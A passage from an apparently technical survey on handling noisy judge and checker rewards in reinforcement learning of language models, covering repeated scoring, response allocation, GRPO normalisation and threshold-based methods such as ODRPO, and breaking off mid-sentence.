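Reward models that write text before giving a score can also benefit from being run several times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write principles for the query, then critique each response, and then score each one from 1 to 10. Unlike an ordinary reward model, DeepSeek-GRM can give different scores on each call because it writes different principles.

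Liu and colleagues' "voting" method adds up the scores from k calls, which ranks responses exactly as averaging does. The sum also gives a finer scale, with 73 possible totals from eight calls compared with 10 possible scores from one. They suggest that each set of principles acts as one perspective on the response, and that more perspectives reflect real judgement more accurately.

Shuffling the order of the responses before each call lets repeated scoring correct more kinds of error. If a judge favours whichever response comes first, repeating the call with the same order repeats that error. Shuffling makes the error vary between calls, so averaging can remove it. Varying any other arbitrary feature of the prompt would do the same for errors that depend on that feature.

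Some votes deserve more weight than others. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had already led another model to the correct ranking. For GPT-4o the figures were 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8%. The filtered principles were selected using the correct rankings, so they show what good selection could achieve rather than what a judge can do unaided. To approximate this selection, Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model to predict whether a critique is correct and used it to filter the votes. They report that filtering worked better than plain voting, and that sampling the 27-billion-parameter model repeatedly helped more than using larger models of up to 671 billion parameters.

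Voting makes a judge more consistent, but it helps only where the judge is right more often than wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that a large enough vote on the answer to a question settles on the more probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. The same holds for a judge choosing between two responses. The majority of nine calls is right 73% of the time if the judge is right on 60% of calls, but only 27% of the time if it is right on 40%.

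### A training run with ten verdicts per response

Developers want better policies, which benchmarks of judges don't measure. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) includes a training experiment where each score combined ten verdicts. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A stronger teacher model read each response and judged whether it could have written that response itself, and GRPO rewarded the policy for getting a yes. The policy never saw correct answers or the teacher's own solutions.

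In the main experiments the teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which returns the probability it assigns to each answer, so one call gives a graded score. GPT-5 Mini returns only text, so the training program asked it for ten verdicts on each response. If m of the ten were yes, the reward was log((m + 1)/12). The added constants keep the logarithm finite when m is zero. A run with 8,000 responses needed 80,000 verdicts.

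Even ten verdicts give a coarse score. The share of yes verdicts can take only eleven values, and its standard error can be as large as 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a single verdict. The paper warns that responses of similar quality will often be ranked in the wrong order.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 57.9% | +13.3 points |
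| KodCode (programming) | 38.8% | +6.9 points |
| Spider (database queries) | 47.9% | +15.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.7% | −22.7 points |

On GSM8K the teacher already accepted 85% of the responses at the start, which left the policy little to learn from. The policy also drifted into writing its final answers in a notation that the accuracy checker rejects, so the fall in measured accuracy is partly due to formatting. Collecting more teacher verdicts per response would not have prevented this drift, because the reward did not penalise the notation.

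The experiment shows that averaged verdicts can serve as a training reward, but it used one random seed per task and never varied the number of verdicts, so it doesn't show whether ten were better than one. A pilot with DeepSeek V4 Flash provides somewhat closer evidence by comparing graded and binary rewards. Training on the logarithm of the teacher's yes-probability improved accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across GSM8K and KodCode. Training on a plain yes or no, based on whether that probability exceeded one half, improved it by 7.3 points. The standard errors were about 2 points, again with one seed. Averaging sampled verdicts is a way to recover the graded score when the provider hides the probabilities.

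### Giving more calls to the noisier responses

Repeated scoring takes fewer calls if the developer can skip the repeats that matter least. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton look for how to divide a fixed number of calls among responses to minimise the largest error in any response's estimated mean score. If the variance of each response's scores were known, the next call would go to the response with the highest ratio of variance to calls so far. Each response would then receive calls in proportion to its variance, and all the averages would end up about equally precise.

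Suppose nine responses have a score variance of 1 and a tenth has a variance of 9. To reduce the error variance of each response's average score to 1, we need nine calls for the tenth response and one for each of the others, or 18 in total. Giving every response nine calls would take 90. In general, varying the number of calls reduces the total by a factor equal to the largest variance divided by the average variance, so it saves nothing when all responses are equally noisy.

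Real variances are unknown. The practical version of the method, called ROBIN-HOOD, first scores every response the same number of times to estimate its variance. It then applies the same rule to a deliberately high estimate of each variance, so that a few similar scores at the start do not make a noisy response look settled. For K responses, B calls in total and Gaussian noise, Saha and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error is at most a constant times

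√( (sum of the variances / B) × log(4KB/δ) )

Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this matches what the rule achieves with known variances.

Saha and colleagues tested ROBIN-HOOD on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small judges scored each response 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulation drew the result of each call from these stored scores. With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16% to 36% below that of equal allocation. Saha and colleagues conclude that the method roughly halves the number of calls needed. But in their results, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls did better than equal allocation with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and somewhat worse in the other four.

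The difficulty for reinforcement learning is the initial round, which took about 20 calls per response in the experiment, far more than most developers would use in total. At the experiment's settings, the theorem requires about 400 initial calls per response, four times the larger budget. The result also depended on a tuned parameter, and with a poorly chosen value, the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

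Improving a noisy score is also not always worthwhile. Lail and Markham used the spread of a small judge's scores to decide how many times to call a large one, and reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Calling the small judge eight times for every response reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. The spread only weakly predicted which verdicts were wrong, and rescoring some of the four responses rarely changed which came first. For now, a small fixed number of calls to a cheap judge looks like the better choice.

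### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

A judge can become more accurate without the policy improving. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compares policies trained with the same DeepSeek teacher judging either who wrote a response or whether it was correct. On mathematics, the correctness judge ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the authorship judge, but the resulting policies scored 68.9% and 68.8%. On everyday reasoning, the judges' accuracies were 80% and 72%, and the policies scored 71.7% and 70.3%, a gap well within the variation between seeds.

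Training with a perfect scorer, the answer key, did not always produce the best policy. Policies trained with it averaged 69.0% on everyday reasoning, below both policies trained with judges, and two of the three runs collapsed into giving a bare answer letter without any reasoning. Graded scores almost never tied, but across the four tasks the answer key gave all four responses in a group the same score in 74% to 93% of groups, and tied groups produce no update.

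In a second example, Zheng and colleagues measured how much a judge's score changed when they reworded a travel plan for several people without altering its content. For groups of eight travellers, scores from a fixed rubric had about half the variance of single overall scores. Yet the policy trained on the rubric satisfied travellers slightly less than the one trained on overall scores (6.31 compared with 6.50). Their own method, which scores each traveller's satisfaction separately and combines the results with fixed weights, was also steadier and trained the best policy, at 7.07. However, it differs from the others in much besides steadiness, including its use of programs to check facts.

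These results are a good reason not to expect a ten-point gain on RewardBench 2 to produce a ten-point gain in the policy. But they all compare scorers that reward different things. Averaging more calls to one judge leaves its expected score for every response unchanged, so the policy is trained toward the same target with less noise. Only training runs that vary the number of calls and keep the judge fixed can measure how much this helps.

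A cleaner signal also makes the policy follow the judge's mistakes more closely. For the judge in the first table, scoring each response four times instead of once strengthens the expected push towards high-scoring responses by a factor of about 1.6. If that judge also slightly prefers long answers, the push towards length grows by the same factor.

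## The case for scoring once and generating more responses

A policy gradient adds up contributions from hundreds of responses, so a large batch may cancel most of the scoring noise even if each response is scored only once.

### Why noise leaves the expected update unchanged

In the plain policy gradient, a response with score r and baseline b contributes (r − b) ∇ log π to the update. If call noise e changes the score to r + e, the contribution becomes

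(r − b) ∇ log π + e ∇ log π

Once the policy has generated the response, ∇ log π is fixed. The noise averages to zero whatever the response is, so the second term does too. The expected update is therefore the same as with noise-free scores.

Noise does make individual updates more erratic. With B independent responses scored k times each, the variance of the update is

(sampling variance + noise variance / k) / B

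Sampling variance comes from which responses the policy happened to generate, and noise variance comes from randomness in a single judge call. Scoring each response more times reduces only the noise term, while generating more responses reduces both. If the two variances are equal, doubling the number of responses halves the total variance, while scoring each response twice instead of once cuts it by a quarter.

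For the judge in the previous section with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25, the noise variance is about four times the sampling variance, assuming the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to the scores. Matching the precision of 100 perfectly scored responses then takes either 500 responses scored once (500 judge calls) or 200 responses scored four times (800 judge calls). For any fixed number of judge calls, the formula gives the lowest variance when k is 1. Repeated scoring can still save compute overall, but only because generating extra responses also takes compute.

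Errors also cancel across updates. If the learning rate is small, the policy barely changes over ten consecutive updates, so their errors cancel much as they would in one batch ten times as large.

Evolution strategies rely on the same cancellation, and since 2025 some researchers have used them to fine-tune language models. The training program makes slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its parameters. It scores each copy's responses to a batch of prompts, then moves the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. Each copy's score is an average over many responses, and the update is a sum over many copies. This implicit averaging can cancel a judge's random errors at both stages, even if the judge scores each response only once.

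### What a new response adds

A new response may contain an answer that the group lacked. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time. The chance that a group contains at least one solution is 34% with eight responses, 56% with 16, and 81% with 32. If all eight responses are wrong, rescoring them cannot give the optimiser a correct one to reinforce.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models the policy as choosing among a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong. In its equations, training can only shift probability between lines of reasoning the policy already uses, so a correct one it never produces stays at zero probability. The paper also compares the random fluctuations from sampling a group of responses to genetic drift in a small population. These fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size, and they remain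 even when the scorer is perfect.

### When a checker is sometimes wrong

Pass-or-fail checkers need a slightly different argument, because their errors do not average to zero. An error can only lower the score of a correct response and only raise the score of an incorrect one. Rad and colleagues describe such a checker by its false-positive rate (FP), the share of incorrect responses it passes, and its false-negative rate (FN), the share of correct responses it fails. They combine the two into Youden's index:

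J = 1 − FP − FN

J is the pass rate of correct responses minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. A perfect checker has J = 1, a checker that passes both kinds equally often has J = 0, and a checker that passes incorrect responses more often than correct ones has a negative J.

If the errors are otherwise random, an incorrect response has an expected score of FP and a correct one has an expected score of FP + J. Subtracting the baseline removes the shared FP, so the expected plain gradient is J times the gradient from a perfect checker. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7, so the expected gradient has the same direction as the perfect checker's and 70% of its size.

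GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the scores. In a large group, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of responses that pass. Rad and colleagues use this gap to derive an equation for p, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt incorrectly. In its simplest form, with learning rate η, it is

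rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p does not tend to rise or fall. If J is below zero, p rises until the policy is always wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with positive J changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", and estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

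The slowdown can be much larger than that towards the end of training. When the policy is almost always right, a perfect checker passes nearly everything, so σ becomes small and GRPO magnifies the rare failures. A checker with false negatives keeps failing correct responses, so σ stays large. By the equation, a policy that starts with a 50% failure rate and trains on the checker with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives needs about 2.6 times as many steps as with a perfect checker to reach a 1% failure rate, and about 21 times as many to reach 0.01%.

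Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight responses. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the results independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved on its first attempt. Before training, this share was about 12.8%.

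| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change follows the sign of J, and at J = 0.7 the policy made 73% of the gain it made with perfect checking. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly an artefact, because the training software gave a score of zero to responses that ran past the length limit, which adds false negatives.

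The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formula for late training, but under that formula, checkers without false negatives should do better, and here they did worse. The gap J/σ explains the result better. At the start, 87% of responses were wrong, so a 70% false-positive rate let many of them pass and made σ large. The large-group gap was 0.68 with false positives only and 1.55 with false negatives only. For groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at about 0.60 and 0.75, but in the same order. By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm than false positives once most responses are right.

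### Training on flipped test results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger set of noise experiments on Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and a response's score is the share it passes. In the main experiment, the training program inverted every test result in a randomly chosen fraction of the groups. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over two late checkpoints and three to six runs per setting. The model scored 0.487 before training.

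| Groups inverted | Validation score | Change from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Inverting a fifth of the groups lowered the score by less than a point on average, though the interval includes a loss of almost three points. In a preliminary test on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% when the program inverted 30% of the groups, compared with 54.0% before training. That test used one run per setting and a different optimiser.

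Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if the program inverts a fraction p of groups, the expected advantages are 1 − 2p times the clean ones. At p = 20%, they keep their direction and 60% of their size, and averaging over many groups recovers the signal. A judge's call noise instead affects each response separately. Plesner and colleagues compared four noise patterns, each with a 10% flip rate. The scores below are from the end of training.

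| What the program flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The two patterns that treat each response separately lowered performance by 2 to 5 points, while inverting whole groups at the same flip rate barely lowered it. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. The difference probably comes from solved problems. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, inverting the whole group leaves them tied, and ties produce no update. Flipping each response's results with a probability of 10% breaks the tie 81% of the time, and GRPO then rewards some correct programs and penalizes others. This happens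 often late in training, when most problems are solved.

Part of the reward was also free of noise. The program never flipped the −0.25 penalty for a response without a properly marked block of code, so some of the gain from 0.487 may come from better formatting rather than better programming.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a final score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.652, and its validation score fell during training while the judge's scores rose. Each result comes from a single run. Both judges ran at temperature 0, so repeating their calls would probably have changed little.

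The judge runs show the main weakness of the tolerance experiments. Random flips affect all incorrect responses equally often, but a real judge may accept one kind of mistake every time and reject the others. If that kind makes up a fifth of incorrect responses, the false-positive rate starts at 20%, which looks harmless. As the policy learns to make that mistake, the rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues' theory allows the error rates to change over time, but their experiments kept them fixed. Plesner and colleagues state that their results do not establish robustness to persistent errors, and they cite Zhu and Kang, who argue that noisy data hurts this kind of training.

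### Dividing responses among prompts

A developer who generates more responses must also decide how to divide them among prompts. If each response to prompt i has gradient variance vᵢ, averaging over nᵢ responses reduces the variance to vᵢ/nᵢ. For a fixed total number of responses, the sum of these variances is smallest when one more response to any prompt would reduce it by the same amount. That reduction is about vᵢ/nᵢ², so nᵢ must be proportional to √vᵢ (the square-root rule).

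For pass-or-fail scores, the reward variance of a prompt with success rate p is p(1 − p). Suppose the gradient variance is proportional to the reward variance, and we have 94 responses to divide among three prompts that the policy solves 50%, 10% and 2% of the time. The rule assigns them 50, 30 and 14 responses, respectively. An equal split would need 22% more responses to reach the same total variance.

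Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, based the training method VIP on this principle. Before each step, VIP predicts the policy's success rate on every prompt in the batch from recent results on similar prompts. It then chooses how many responses to generate for each prompt, between a lower and an upper limit, to minimise the total gradient variance. For RLOO, a relative of GRPO in which each response's baseline is the mean score of the others, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), so the square-root rule applies to n − 1.

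With an average of eight responses per prompt, VIP raised the accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO from 3.4% to 9.7%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 18.3% to 30.6%. Predicting success rates and allocating responses added about 1% to training time. VIP also did better in most other comparisons, but for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%.

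*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the square-root rule but assigns responses in proportion to the reward variance itself. In the example above, that gives 65, 24 and 5 responses, and the total gradient variance is the same as with equal division. This holds for any set of prompts if gradient variance is proportional to reward variance and no limits apply to the allocation. The method still beat GRPO, with an average accuracy of 32.7% against 29.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks, but it also changes the advantages, and the gain could come from that change.

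The savings are largest when each prompt gets many responses. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) generate a few pilot responses to each prompt, then generate the rest for prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as their method to reach the target accuracy. With 16 per prompt, it needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many.

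### How judge noise misleads the allocation

All these methods assume that a wide spread of scores means a wide spread in quality. With a noisy judge, the observed variance also includes the call variance. Suppose the responses to one prompt have a quality variance of 1 and a call variance of 0.5. Responses to a second prompt have a quality variance of only 0.2, but they are hard to score, so their call variance is 4. The observed variances are 1.5 and 4.2, so the square-root rule allocates 63% of the responses to the second prompt. If the rule used only the quality variances, it would allocate 31%.

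The same thing happens with pass-or-fail checkers. If a checker wrongly fails 30% of correct answers, a prompt that the policy always solves will have a pass rate of about 70%, which is inside the range that Kim and colleagues treat as worth more responses. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) repeatedly generate more responses for the prompts with the highest observed reward variance. Their method needed up to 2.3 times fewer responses than GRPO on mathematics with automatic checkers. With a noisy judge, the same selection would favour prompts with noisy scores.

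The square-root rule is mathematically correct here, since noisy scores make a prompt's gradient less precise and more responses make it more precise. But if the responses to a prompt are all equally good, the expected gradient for that prompt is zero, and every response adds only noise. The best allocation would drop the prompt, but the rule gives it extra responses because it minimises variance without accounting for how much there is to learn.

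Nguyen and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work. One remedy is to estimate the call variance and subtract it, as Chen and colleagues do in their test of judge configurations, but this requires scoring at least some responses more than once. A developer who prefers single scores may therefore still need a small sample of repeated scores to decide how to allocate the new responses.

### When the update is not linear in the score

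The proof that noise leaves the expected update unchanged holds only if the score enters the update as a plain multiplier. GRPO breaks this condition by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which noise inflates. If the judge is noisier on some prompts, those prompts get less weight in the expected update, and a bigger batch does not correct this.

Clipping, which limits how far one batch can shift the policy, is another exception. Plesner and colleagues show that it has no effect while the policy is still the one that generated the batch. But developers often make several updates from the same batch, and once the policy has moved far enough to reach the limit, flipped rewards do more than scale down the expected gradient. Adam, the optimiser Plesner and colleagues used, also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Noise makes the gradients larger, so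 Adam takes shorter steps in the useful direction.

The proof does not cover rejection sampling at all, which is why extra prompts cannot make up for noisy scores there.

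## The case for changing how scores become updates

A developer can also limit the harm from noise by changing the formula that turns scores into advantages, which requires no extra responses or scores. Patel and colleagues argue that one stray score can distort the advantages of a whole group, because it shifts the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to compute each one. Most of the distortion comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

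### How the division amplifies noise

Suppose a judge gives four equally good responses the scores 7, 7, 7 and 8. Subtracting the mean (7.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the first three responses an advantage of −0.58 and the last +1.73. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10 would give exactly the same advantages. A one-point error by the judge therefore gets the same weight in the update as an eight-point difference in quality.

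This happens because the division makes the average squared advantage in a group equal to 1, however small the differences between the scores. The only exception is when all the scores are equal, which makes every advantage zero.

Averaging more scores does not solve this problem. Suppose the judge scores each of the four responses 16 times and the averages are 7.25, 7.31, 7.19 and 7.25. The differences have shrunk to a sixteenth of a point, but the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so the update is as large as before. Averaging also makes such updates more common, because it breaks ties. If the judge gives each of these responses a 7 three-quarters of the time and an 8 otherwise, all four tie 32% of the time with single scores but only 0.6% of the time with averages of 16 scores.

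Averaging still helps in groups where the responses differ in quality, so its value depends on how many such groups a batch contains. Suppose the responses have a quality variance of 1 for half the prompts and 0 for the other half, and the call variance is 1 for every prompt. The table shows how much of the batch's total squared advantage comes from noise, assuming large groups.

| Scores per response | With the division | Without the division |
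|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 33% |
| 16 | 53% | 11% |

With the division, the share can't fall below 50%, because the groups with no useful signal always contribute half of the total. Their random effects still cancel out over many updates, so they mostly slow training, but extra judge calls won't shrink them, no matter how many are added.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language models trained to act over several turns, derive a lower bound that helps to make this precise. If each advantage is the score minus the expected score for that prompt, with no division, then for a group of G responses

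expected squared error of the gradient ≥ (σ² / G) × average of ‖∇ log π‖²

where σ² is the variance of the call noise and ‖∇ log π‖ is the length of the gradient direction for a response. Averaging k scores replaces σ² with σ²/k, so the bound falls as k rises. The proof does not cover the division, but its effect on a group of equally good responses is easy to work out. All the spread in their scores is noise with standard deviation σ/√k. Dividing by that standard deviation turns σ²/k into 1 (approximately, in a large group), and k drops out of the formula.

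### Training without the division

The obvious remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, and a reward model scored eight responses to each prompt. They compared training with and without the division for plain GRPO and for two versions that multiply the score by a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. One bonus rewarded unusual four-word sequences and the other rewarded a different meaning. Each cell shows the result with the division and then without it.

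| What the score rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | ArenaHard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual phrases | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine results improved, and the one decline is well within its margin of error of three to four points. A language model judged both win rates, so any bias in that judge could affect both. Removing the division also changes the size of the advantages, which changes the balance between the scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This could explain part of the gain.

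The scorer here was a reward model, which returns essentially the same score each time it scores a given response. The noise that the division amplified was therefore persistent error, and scoring the responses again would not have reduced it. Changing the update rule has the advantage of limiting the effect of small errors, whether they persist or vary between scorings.

### When the division is harmless or useful

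Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where an automatic checker gave noise-free scores of 0 or 1. Equally good responses get identical scores there, so the division has no noise to amplify. The division is also harmless if every group has about the same spread of scores, because it then multiplies all the advantages by about the same constant.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can help when success is rare. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, subtracting the mean gives it an advantage of 0.94, and the division raises this to 3.87. When half the responses succeed, it only doubles the advantages. The division thus puts relatively more weight on hard prompts, where each success is more informative.

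This may explain a result that favors keeping the division. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division and also changes how the loss handles response length. The two reached nearly the same peak success rates on a box-pushing puzzle and two kinds of mathematics problem. On FrozenLake, a navigation game that rewards only reaching the goal, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, but a gap that large is a good reason to test removing it on each task first.

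Patel and colleagues provide a second warning with one of their baselines, MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. Once the policy is reasonably good, the mean of scores from 1 to 10 varies little between groups, so MaxRL behaves much like GRPO without division by the standard deviation. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a noisy judge, MaxRL did worse than GRPO on factual grounding (14.2% against 19.0%) and general chat (53.2% against 56.9%), and slightly better on following instructions. However, dividing by a mean near 8 also makes the advantages much smaller, which may have weakened the training.

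A compromise is to divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the updates steady and gives a group scored 7, 7, 7, 8 an eighth of the influence of a group scored 2, 2, 2, 10.

Another option is to keep GRPO's formula but skip the groups whose scores vary least. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by score variance and train only on the smallest set that accounts for, say, 90% of the total. If a batch held only the two groups just mentioned, the filter would drop the first, which has less than 2% of the total variance. With GRPO, filtering raised the peak success rate on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%.

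A noisy judge can cause errors in this filter, as it can in methods that allocate responses by score variance. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made the moves in FrozenLake increasingly random. Filtering was clearly better than no filtering up to 50% randomness, but had no advantage at 80% to 100%.

### Splitting a score into thresholds

ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, works on whole-number scores such as 1 to 10. It computes the advantages as follows:

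1. For each threshold from 1 to 10, record whether each response scored at least that much. A score of 7 becomes seven passes and three fails.
2. At each threshold, compute advantages from the passes and fails as GRPO would, by subtracting the share of responses that passed and dividing by the standard deviation. A threshold that every response passes, or none does, contributes nothing.
3. Multiply the advantages at each threshold by a weight, and add them up for each response.
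4. Rescale the totals across the batch.

The weights are meant to concentrate training on thresholds that some responses reach and others miss. If a share μ of the group passes threshold k, the "Gini" weight is

√k × (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ))

The term 4μ(1 − μ) is largest when half the group passes, and √k gives higher thresholds more weight. The "Gini-median" weight also multiplies 4μ(1 − μ) by a factor that shrinks as the threshold falls further below the group's median score.

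The table shows how this affects the advantages when one score is stray, using eight responses scored 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7 and 2, where the last deserved an 8. At thresholds 3 to 7 only the last response fails, at threshold 8 four pass and four fail, and at threshold 9 only the first passes. Each column is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 so that the columns can be compared. The Gini-median column uses 7.5 as the median.

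| Score | GRPO, had the last score been 8 | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +0.96 | +1.17 | +1.47 |
| 8 (three responses) | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.44 | +0.58 | +0.63 |
| 7 (three responses) | −1.13 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.18 | −0.44 |
| 2 (deserved 8) | +0.38 | −2.50 | −2.54 | −2.36 | −2.02 |

Under GRPO, the stray 2 lowers the mean so much that the optimiser no longer discourages the weakest responses. Splitting the score into thresholds does not fix this by itself. The mis-scored response wrongly fails the six thresholds from 3 to 8, and at the first five it is the only one that fails, so the standard deviations there are small and dividing by them enlarges the advantages. Adding Gini-median weights restores some of the negative advantage for the responses scored 7, but the mis-scored response still gets a strong push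 in the wrong direction.

The weights protect much less against scores that are too high. If the example is mirrored, so that the scores are 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and a stray 10, GRPO gives the response that scored 10 an advantage of +2.50, and Gini-median ODRPO gives it +2.52. The median factor reduces only the thresholds below the median, and √k gives the high ones more weight. This is a weakness if the judge's typical mistake is to score bad responses too high.

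Patel and colleagues tested ODRPO using one judge score per response, with both GRPO's and MaxRL's division at each threshold. The table compares each baseline with the Gini-median version. FACTS measures whether answers stick to a supplied document, AlpacaEval measures the win rate against the policy before training, and IFEval uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions.

| Policy and baseline | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
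|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0% → 20.0% | 56.9% → 58.1% | 64.8% → 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2% → 16.3% | 53.2% → 57.2% | 66.1% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2% → 13.0% | 55.3% → 56.4% | 65.2% → 65.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7% → 13.3% | 55.3% → 56.0% | 64.3% → 66.4% |

The headline improvement of 14.8% is a relative gain on FACTS, where the score rose about two points, from 14.2% to 16.3%. Most of the other gains are around one point, and on IFEval ODRPO made no difference in one case and did worse in another. The results have no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a plain win rate of 57% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone, which is larger than three of the four AlpacaEval gains. In ODRPO's favour, scores on FACTS and AlpacaEval improved in all four settings, and it added no measurable training time. Reward also fell suddenly partway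 through the GRPO run with the 7-billion-parameter policy, which did not happen in the ODRPO runs.

It is less clear that the gains come from limiting the effect of stray scores. Patel and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with equal weights, which give no such protection in the worked example. That version averaged 47.8% over the three benchmarks, compared with 47.5% and 48.1% for the two weighted versions and 46.9% for GRPO. It also had the best AlpacaEval result, 59.3%.

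A more likely explanation, at least for the comparison with GRPO, is that ODRPO preserves the size of the gaps between scores. One threshold separates the responses in a group scored 7, 7, 7, 8, while eight separate those in a group scored 2, 2, 2, 10. If the thresholds have equal weights, the second group gets advantages eight times as large. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would give the same ratio. A run with that simpler formula would show whether the thresholds add anything, but Patel and colleagues compared ODRPO only with GRPO and MaxRL.

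They also give a theoretical reason to prefer thresholds. With three or more score levels, GRPO's expected update is not the gradient of any single objective, so there is no one quantity that training steadily improves. For ODRPO with equal weights and large groups, there is such an objective:

sum over thresholds k of (2/π) × arcsin √P(score ≥ k)

The guarantee concerns the expected update, so it doesn't show that ODRPO handles noise better. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gini-median weights and the rescaling across the batch both break the guarantee, and their experiments used that rescaling.

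### Correcting for known error rates

With a pass-or-fail checker, a developer who knows how often the checker errs can try to build that knowledge into the update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do it. Their backward correction replaces each score of 0 or 1 with

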